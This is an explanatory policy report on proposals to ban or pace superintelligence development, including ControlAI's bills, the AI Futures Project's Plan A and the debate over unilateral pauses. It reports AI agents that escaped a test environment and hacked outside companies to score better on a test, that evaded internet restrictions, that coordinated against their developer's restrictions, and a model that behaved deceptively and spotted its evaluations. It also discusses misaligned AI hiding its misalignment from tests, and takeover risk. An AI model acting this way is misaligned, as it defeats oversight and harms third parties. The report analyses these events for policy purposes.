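The American definition covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI than to superintelligence, and "broad range" might be stretched to include today's best models. A legislature could be more exact, as the Forecasting Research Institute is in its test for AGI. But an AI that failed such a test could still be very good at hacking and persuasion. A precise list of tasks would make the law clearer to a company's lawyers, and would also make it easier for the company to stay just outside the law's scope.

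Training compute is far easier to administer, because a company can estimate it before a run begins and inspectors can check it against the chips. But it is a poor proxy for danger. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a large model trained for a harmless purpose, yet miss DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third as much compute. The threshold is also ten times MIRI's proposed ceiling. Under either limit, better algorithms would let a run just below it produce a more capable model each year. The American department would revise the threshold annually, but this would help only if the department was willing to lower it.

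A limit on the computing used to train a model also misses the danger of many copies working together. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in July when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet, exchanged messages and worked together against the company's restrictions. Miotti himself describes superintelligence as "swarms" of autonomous systems.

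The third option is to ban a type of research. ControlAI chose automated AI research because, as Miotti told The Epoch Times, companies hope that AI which improves other AI will snowball towards superintelligence. The ban would apply to laboratories of any size, before anyone had built a dangerous system. But it would cover a good deal of ordinary engineering, since the definition includes AI that designs experiments, generates training data or optimises chips. It would also be easy to get around. An AI acts with the required autonomy only if no person has specified or approved its plans before each material stage, so a company could pay someone to approve every plan, even plans they did not understand. Researchers could also still build superintelligence themselves, provided their models did not improve at the forbidden skills in the process.

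The rules on those skills would probably change the industry most. Under the British bill, deliberately making a model materially better at autonomous hacking counts as facilitating superintelligence, and even an unplanned improvement raises a presumption that the developer ran a substantial risk. A model that improves at programming in general will tend to improve at hacking too, so the bill requires the Home Secretary to regulate abilities that carry over in this way. The Home Secretary must also explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary, but it is hard to see how effective precautions could leave ordinary coding models unaffected.

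The British bans also create a problem for defence, because they bind the Crown and contain no exemption for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A British agency that set out to build a better autonomous hacking system would apparently break the law. The American bill forbids "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans, though existing chatbots can already do this if asked.

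ControlAI has used more than one definition of superintelligence. It also drafted an earlier amendment with Sobel that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Its page on that amendment, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system must be able to do all three. Under the bill, a system may qualify if it can seriously damage British security by defeating just one of the listed authorities.

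### Winning over legislators

ControlAI talks to legislators individually, asks them to sign a public statement, and gets constituents to write to them. It says that since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and has helped tens of thousands of people contact their representatives. By August 2026 it counted more than 125 supporters in the British Parliament, including the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, and more than 30 in Canada. The statement changes little from country to country. For example, the German edition of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that protecting Germans must be a priority, but it calls on Canada to negotiate.

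Independent records confirm some of this influence. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium, and Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that he thanked ControlAI for its support. The regulatory news service MLex, in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), also identifies ControlAI as the drafter of Sobel's bill, and it is unusual for a small organisation to have its own bill introduced in Parliament.

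The counts of supporters are less informative. Sobel describes the coalition of 125 as backing binding rules on the most powerful AI, which falls short of a ban. Miotti reports that more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister to adopt the bill itself. They asked three days after an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about extinction, and in a summer when OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, so it is difficult to tell how much the briefings contributed.

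As evidence of momentum, Miotti also cites an October 2025 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* paraphrases the letter as demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 800 prominent people signed, according to one signatory's commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

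The letter's signatories agree on very little else, and politicians notice that. But the letter calls for a conditional prohibition, whereas Sanders and Casar propose a permanent one and the British bill contains no test for ending its ban. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in ten years could sign the letter in good conscience and still oppose both bills.

### Why not just slow down, and what about China?

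In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He argues in Persuasion that nobody has a technical solution in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people, so slower development would lead to the same outcome. Even if one scientist found a solution, he adds, another company could build such AI without it.

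Slowing AI capabilities is an obvious way to address Miotti's own complaint that they are improving much faster than research on controlling them, so "nothing" is too strong. His argument works better against pacing with no agreed stopping point, since companies might use up the extra time and then build superintelligence anyway. He also thinks waiting is risky, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may make a ban impossible to monitor within a few years.

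Other critics reject the premise that AI could take over. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls this scenario science fiction and warns that a ban would deprive us of useful tools, because the same AI that might design a deadly virus could develop a vaccine against it. The British bill restricts AI that can develop biological weapons independently. It does not prohibit AI that helps human scientists with vaccines. But the ability to develop such weapons independently may well overlap with the ability to do biology independently, so the objection has some force against the bill's rules on skills.

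The usual objection to a national ban is that China would build superintelligence anyway. Miotti answers that superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it, so a country that bans it must also try to prevent its development abroad. Countries with bans would negotiate with the others and deter any that refused, using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He thinks the West has the leverage to do this because it and its partners dominate the supply chain for advanced chips.

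This would restrict China's future supply of chips but leave it with the chips it already has. MIRI's treaty team estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused American industry in about six months, and sanctions rarely change a major power's policy that fast. Miotti's measures are also much milder than the military strikes that MIRI's treaty would allow as a last resort.

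Deterrence would be easier if governments believed Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in building superintelligence. The American president, Donald Trump, evidently doesn't. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, Roll Call reported. Britain could pass its ban without waiting for him, but the bill does not apply to work done and directed wholly abroad, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move its most advanced research to California.

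## A managed slowdown: the AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wants the United States and China to slow AI development together and not build superintelligence until about 2040. Its plan would let AI improve until it matched the best human experts, and then everyone would stop to work on alignment, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop progress almost immediately. The group published the plan on 9 July 2026 as a year-by-year story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Thomas Larsen had the final say on its content, and his co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

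The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to adopt it. It predicts how events would unfold if they did. Without a deal, companies in the story would fully automate AI research in 2030 and reach superintelligence within about a year. Larsen gave roughly even odds on 2030 when the project began, but the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. If they are right, a deal signed in 2029 would come too late. The story's dates are more useful as intervals counted from whenever a president decides to act.

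### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election. The new president then offers China a deal to end the race, and China accepts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept because its leaders also fear social upheaval and loss of control, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit them.

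The rules for 2029 are crude so that inspectors can check them. All new training stops, though people keep using existing models. Each country fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training anything new. Most other countries join by the end of the year, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

Research restarts in 2030 under a cap on capability, which the United States and China raise together. Today's AI companies continue to train and sell models. In 2035, when AI matches or beats top human experts in every field, the cap stops rising for about five years. Researchers can't yet be sure that such AI is aligned, so safety at this stage depends on containing it in secure data centres and monitoring what it does.

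Plan A proposes stopping at this level because expert-level AIs could then do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably not finish in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might finish in a few years if they were honestly trying to help. He thinks a few months would be too short, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment in every test and partly because researchers might have to abandon whole training runs and start again with a different design.

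The difficulty is that people would be relying on AIs with uncertain motives to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Alexander suggests that they use whatever good work they can get from the early systems to make the next ones more trustworthy, and extend trust gradually. If that doesn't work, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In 2040 regulators begin to relax the limits. In Alexander's account, AIs take final control of the most dangerous capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultant's detailed guide to the scenario and its supplements, says that by then people could no longer shut down all the AIs. This last step would therefore be irreversible, although the plan takes great care to keep every earlier step reversible.

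Even with the slowdown, change would feel extremely fast to most people. In Plan A, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by its value. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult, which rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which Plan A calls "a concession to political reality".

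Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic. The authors say they are unsure of the figures too. A much smaller boom would not affect the safety argument, but it would weaken the plan's political appeal, because Alexander hopes to win over people who want rapid growth by promising them more than they expect.

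### The four principles

The first principle is to buy time. Governments would slow AI development whenever they lacked high confidence that the next step was safe. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so, so there would be no world regulator. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who did not trust each other stayed in constant contact about the details.

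Under total research transparency, companies would publish almost everything about how they train models and what happens on their research clusters, but customers' conversations with AI would stay private. Rival laboratories and outside experts could then spot dangerous practices, and a company would find it hard to train a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's authors, adds that openness would help governments write more nuanced safety rules, which is hard when only the companies know how the systems work.

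Wide diffusion of AI follows mostly from these two principles. If the leading companies cannot run ahead and must publish their methods, dozens of others in many countries will catch up. Kokotajlo wants wide diffusion because he fears a few executives, or one president, commanding what he calls giant armies of supergeniuses. He also thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated everyone else's jobs before their own, so that society could see what AI can do before AI began to improve itself.

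The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a danger that the slowdown creates. Companies would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. The scenario's figures imply that the world has the equivalent of about 280 million H100 chips in 2029. By 2034 it has 60 billion, roughly 200 times as many.

Plan A would put each side's new data centres within the other's reach, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually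 assured compute destruction. It would cover only data centres built after the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both countries should return to roughly the computing power they started with.

For the same reason, the Consortium would seek progress through more computing power rather than better algorithms, because nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. But carrying out the threat to destroy data centres would do more economic damage every year. By 2035 most of the work in the economy would depend on the machines in Canada and Mongolia. Neither government would cheat lightly, but both would be reluctant to wreck their own economies over a violation that might turn out to be a misunderstanding.

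### What the authors' numbers rest on

In his article, Alexander claims that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, by the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of computing power. Buyers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare their holdings first. Within a year, the accounts would cover every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth about $18 million. Governments would still be unable to trace about 1% of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images would later reveal about half of these, and governments would offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

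This is a projection of what determined governments could do with inspectors and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that outsiders today cannot trace about 5% of frontier chips. Even 1% of the scenario's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents. These might be scattered among many owners, but a state that gathered them would have 280 times as many chips as a 10,000-chip site, which is already hard to hide from satellites. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would still need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan has to finish within that time.

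Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. This is small compared with the industry's spending, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to prepare. A government that expects automated research in 2027 would need to have started already.

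The odds given for Plan A are personal judgments. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Five of them gave a range of 3–15% in a supplement comparing the plans, which may use a narrower definition. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. In the supplement, the authors' individual estimates of the chance that Plan A would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI range from 70% to 81%, which implies a 19–30% risk of takeover. Takeover and total catastrophe may not be the same thing, but quoting only the 15% makes the plan sound safer than its authors think it is.

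### The alternatives if there is no deal

The scenario sketches four other courses the United States might take in 2029. Lifland compared most of them in the supplement, and Hamamoto reproduces his estimates. In the table, "takeoff" means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize power.

| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
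|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows American companies | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

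Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Much of the difference comes from how much safety research each plan leaves time for, which he estimates at about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. The comparison also depends on the United States letting Chinese inspectors into its data centres. In the Plan C story, American officials refuse, and the negotiations fail.

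The authors disagree about how dangerous the faster plans are. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70%, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. No author puts the risk under Plan A below 19%. If these estimates are comparable, Plan A would hardly reduce the risk Greenblatt sees in Plan C, and someone who shared his view would need other reasons to prefer Plan A, such as avoiding war or dictatorship.

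### A slowdown or a complete stop

Plan S is a complete stop. A new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. People keep using existing models, but governments ban research into better algorithms and check that nobody is using the large stocks of chips for big training runs. Secret projects appear in many places, yet progress is at least ten times slower. This is close to what MIRI wants, and the AI Futures Project thinks it might be better than Plan A because it is simpler and so harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. The Project still prefers Plan A because it expects a complete stop to "plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and the race would then resume with less alignment research done.

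How much a deal's durability matters depends on how the risk of collapse compounds over time. If a deal has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |

If the risk of collapse were 5% a year, a halt meant to last a generation would probably fail, which is the strongest reason to finish within a decade or so. Plan A also has a worrying chance of failing. A deal signed in 2029 would have a 57% chance of lasting until 2040 with a 5% yearly risk, and an 80% chance with a 2% risk. If every collapse led to an AI takeover, the yearly risk would have to be below 3% to match Lifland's 72%.

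The historical record does not show which rate to use. Alexander points out that the START agreements on nuclear arsenals lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. *Five counterintuitive insights* describes the collapse of the Plan A deal as an underrated risk, and a bigger one than secret projects.

The two plans may also differ in their yearly risk of failing. Under Plan A, the governments would have to agree on each rise in the cap and on how to divide chips and robots, while their economies doubled every year or so. Under Plan S, they would mainly have to maintain the halt. If the yearly risk were 5% for Plan A and only 2% for Plan S, Plan S would be as likely to last 28 years as Plan A would be to last until 2040. But a halt offers no citizen's dividend to keep voters loyal, and the temptation to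 restart may grow.

The plans would also leave rivals in different positions if they collapsed in 2036. Under Plan S, the rivals would restart with models not much better than those of 2029 and little new knowledge of alignment. Under Plan A, they would know far more about alignment, but many companies would already have expert-level AI, and the race would be extremely fast unless the data centres were actually destroyed.

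Plan S therefore looks better to people who think alignment may take many decades, or that governments can maintain a simple ban for that long. Plan A looks better if deals tend to fail within a generation and expert-level AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Some opponents also object to where Plan A is heading. A commenter on *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation*, whose objection doesn't depend on how long treaties last, calls handing control to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and would rather use the present momentum to get a halt.

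### Objections

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the computing power that would build up under Plan A to dry tinder. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that a country that broke the deal could jump ahead almost at once by using the software techniques it had banned, and would have many more chips to run them on. By then, many companies and countries would be able to start an intelligence explosion, where only a few could before.

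Davidson acknowledges that Plan A recognises this problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction as the solution. If that mechanism failed, the added risk would depend on how dangerous the world already was. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented any such explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create the disaster it was meant to prevent. This gives people with moderate views of the risk a good reason to hesitate, and it makes the arrangements in Canada and Mongolia important.

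Better algorithms could also help a secret project, whose researchers could read everything the open laboratories published. One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked whether the plan allowed for someone inventing a brain-like design that needs far less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more. That is reasonable for sudden leaps, but steady improvement is also a problem. Alexander accepts that no deal of this kind will work once people can train dangerous AI on university-grade equipment. He expects that to take decades, but it is one more reason for the plan to finish sooner.

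Other readers objected to the surveillance, and several used phrases like "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies with a story about a Washington insider who complained that people in Silicon Valley treat ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. He has a point about chips, since the scenario's threshold of about 2,800 H100-equivalents is some 175 times MIRI's limit of 16, and inspectors would have no interest in anyone's home computer. But the plan would also confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor heavily, to stop people from using new technology to make weapons. By the mid-2030s, those zones would include a large part of the world's industry.

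AI companies would lose their trade secrets and much of the advantage that investors have paid for. Kokotajlo admits that the companies will not like this, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post. He thinks the public has a right to know what values companies are putting into powerful AI. Companies could still earn money by running models for customers, but their margins would presumably be thin because many similar products would be on the market. They would also have less reason to pay for new algorithms. The AI Futures Project would welcome that, but a government that regards its companies' lead as a national asset would not, and the United States has the most to lose.

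Even a government willing to adopt Plan A would find gaps in it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about research but complains that the plan contains only half a deal. The plan details how each side could monitor and destroy the other's chips, but includes no procedures for making decisions together. This omission is serious because the cap has to move many times between 2030 and 2040. Officials from the two countries will disagree about whether some new model is safe, and the only sanction the plan describes fully is destroying most of the world's computing power.

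Semafor's *View* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the group was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped savvier people would be inspired by it to write a more appealing plan. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement was more specific, objecting that the story assumes American leaders will by 2028 see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. The reader added that the story ignores the possibility that a frightened government would take over the AI companies, which might be more popular with voters than a complicated treaty.

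The authors concede much of this in their low odds. They want a plan ready when a crisis comes, and Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point. The details may not survive until then. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the five ideas he thinks most people will take from the plan: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it, and expect rapid change anyway. His list omits total research transparency, although the plan relies on it to make the slowdown safe.

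### What the group wants now

Since July the AI Futures Project has focused more on what the United States could do alone. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and inviting China to match them later. Slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy American methods.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports this with an estimate that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would use up much of their lead but probably not all of it. This is more hopeful than MIRI's estimate of six months, but MIRI was considering a full pause, whereas American companies would still make progress under a mild slowdown.

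Across the interview with Rodriguez and Cox and a one-page summary that the group added in September, its requests to the US government are:

- limit how much computing power AI companies may use for research, for instance by reserving 80% for serving customers;
- track where AI chips go;
- protect employees who report dangerous practices;
- make companies tell the government and the public more about their most advanced systems;
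- enforce the export controls on chips (in the interview, Kokotajlo would also accept repealing them);
- hire more people who understand AI;
- pay for research on verification devices.

Of these, only the limit on research would slow AI development much by itself. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. Under the August post's proposal, companies would reserve 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open, leaving 5% for everything else. Each version would give customers more AI and probably lower prices, so the rule should win support more easily than a ban.

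But the delay would be temporary. If a company doubled its computing power every year, it would make up for a cut from 50% to 20% in about 16 months, and for a cut to 10% in a little over two years. Inspectors would also need to know who was using the models. An AI doing research for its developer looks much like one serving a customer, and a company could set up a friendly customer to do the research on its behalf. The August post offers a further option that would help, letting companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

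Tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers would not slow anyone down. But the searches in 2029 would go faster if the government already had years of sales records, and employees are most likely to notice when a company has quietly moved its research onto chips it had reserved for customers.

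## Pacing the frontier, and whether one company should stop first

Pacing means deliberately slowing the most dangerous AI development while other development and use continue. The heads of several leading AI companies now say they favour it, and more than a thousand of their employees have asked governments to prepare for it. ControlAI thinks pacing would do nothing to prevent extinction. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether a company that fears its own work should stop before its rivals do.

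### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately. The signatories argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

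SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. But OpenAI wrote in its statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, that it expects the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", so its endorsement did not oblige it to slow down.

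Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus called this rhetoric that required no sacrifice. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he predicts that the company will never use the option and notes that it was about to sell shares to the public. The letter is open to the same suspicion, but its modest request also explains why so many people could sign it. It is good evidence that AI researchers want governments to be able to slow AI development, but tells us little about when they would want that to happen.

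### The summer's incidents and the companies' pauses

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also held up its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training of its most capable models when an agent got around its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. A week later it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive and more inclined to act without permission than its predecessor.

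These pauses were expensive, but OpenAI decided when each would end. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because about half the time it recognised that they were testing it. OpenAI released it anyway. The company has shown that it will stop briefly to fix a fault, but not that it will wait until researchers can show that a model is safe.

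### Amodei's three steps

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, before his stock options had vested, he accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, says his posts drew more than 100 million views. Days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises its three steps:

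1. Independent evaluators from outside organisations work inside the AI companies.
2. The industry agrees on common safety standards within democratic countries.
3. Governments eventually make global agreements.

The plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips. A company can let evaluators in without anyone else's agreement, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of one company moving first and a rival following, though neither had to stop training.

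Progress since then has been modest. Anthropic let METR's staff in for their October assessment, though with heavy redactions. In November, Mowshowitz described OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded" (*AI #195*). He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

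The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would choose the evaluators, and whether an industry body should decide how much risk the public must accept. It also warns that American antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict production. A government could answer all three objections by appointing the evaluators and giving companies legal permission to coordinate. Amodei has since published a second essay proposing elements for federal legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei simply assumes good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that assumption is wrong, evaluators might find that a company follows its safety procedures perfectly and is still heading for disaster.

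### The case for keeping the lead

In October Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He says its supporters believe that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals keep racing, that its employees should quit, and that a country in the same position should restrict AI even if it acts alone. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander mainly argues that much of our chance of survival lies in worlds where the race continues, and that in those worlds we need careful companies at the front.

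Alexander wants these companies to build very powerful AI well before anyone else, then use their lead to make it safer. In a passage quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says they would release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtook them. As under Plan A, AI would do most of the alignment research, so a month with the most capable models would be worth much more than a month now. In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he warned that a badly enforced pause mainly hurts the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey it.

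Alexander gives a really good version of this plan, with help from US regulation, at least a 90% chance of working. Lifland gave a similar plan 45%. Alexander's assumption that the plan would be unusually well run hardly explains such a large gap. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

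Even six months may be optimistic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than one month. In late September Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge, but by 19 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is only a rough measure, because companies may have better unreleased models. If leads are this short, Alexander's plan leaves almost no time for safety work.

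Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the plan amounts to saying that we are the good guys, so we should build dangerous AI first. The problem is that every company can say this about itself. Mowshowitz also rejects the excuse that someone else would build the AI anyway, though he agrees with Alexander that we need a plan in case there is no global pause. He thinks public resignations and warnings, in moderation, would help in that case too.

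### Irving's conditional pause

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. He proposes that one frontier developer stop its large training runs, and perhaps its small capability experiments too, and move the staff to work on alignment and products. The developer would resume training if the others did not follow.

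Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its only rival. It could race to the critical point, where the next model might escape control, and spend its three-month lead on safety work there. Or it could stop now for two months and resume if the rival has not stopped by then. If the rival does stop, both stay stopped for a year. Suppose also that a month of safety work now is worth a quarter of a month of safety work at the critical point.

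If the rival follows, the leader gets twelve months of early safety work, equivalent to three months at the critical point, and keeps its three-month lead, for a total of six months. If the rival refuses, the leader gets two months of early work, equivalent to half a month, and has one month of lead left, for a total of one and a half. Without a pause, it would have had three months. Pausing therefore gains three months or loses one and a half, so it is worth trying if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of following.

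The table repeats the calculation for other leads, in months of safety work at the critical point.

| Leader's advantage | Races on | Pauses, rival follows | Pauses, rival refuses | Break-even chance that the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 7.5 | 33% |

A company with a one-month lead falls behind if its pause fails. In the table, this counts as zero, because the rival would reach the critical point first and might ignore everything the other company had learned. This is a serious loss if the rival is reckless, but one month would not have added much safety anyway. With a nine-month lead, a failed pause still leaves seven months. The most awkward case is a lead only just long enough to be useful. If fixing a dangerous fault at the critical point took two months, a company with a three-month lead would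 have time to do it if it had not paused, but not after a failed pause.

The rival's choice also depends on the size of the lead. If it refuses to pause, it gains two months on the leader, which puts it in front if it was one month behind but changes little if it was nine months behind. If it follows, it gives up that gain but gets a year for its own safety work, during which the leader cannot reach the critical point. A close rival therefore has more reason to refuse than a distant one, which makes a shared pause less likely if the leading companies are nearly level. Irving's condition limits how much ground the leader loses to a rival that refuses, because the leader resumes after two months. Under an unconditional pause, the rival could keep training until it was far ahead.

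The result depends heavily on how much early safety work is worth. If a month of safety work now were worth half a month at the critical point, a company with at least two months' lead would need only a 14% chance that its rival followed. If it were worth a tenth of a month, the company would need a 60% chance. Alexander and Irving could agree on the game and still make opposite recommendations because they disagreed about how useful today's alignment research is.

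Adding companies makes the pause harder to justify. If three rivals each had a 70% chance of following, and decided independently, all three would follow only 34% of the time. In practice they would watch one another, so the second company to stop might lead the others to stop too. The example also leaves out the chips that would accumulate during a year's pause, the problem Tom Davidson raised about Plan A.

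### What rivals would need to see

A rival needs to know that the leader has stopped before it stops too, and the leader then needs to know whether the rival has followed. New releases are the easiest thing to observe. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone caught up with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anyone could have checked whether Anthropic was doing so. But a company that releases nothing can still train models and use them for its own research, which is what worries the letter's signatories. In any case, both companies had released new top models by 19 November.

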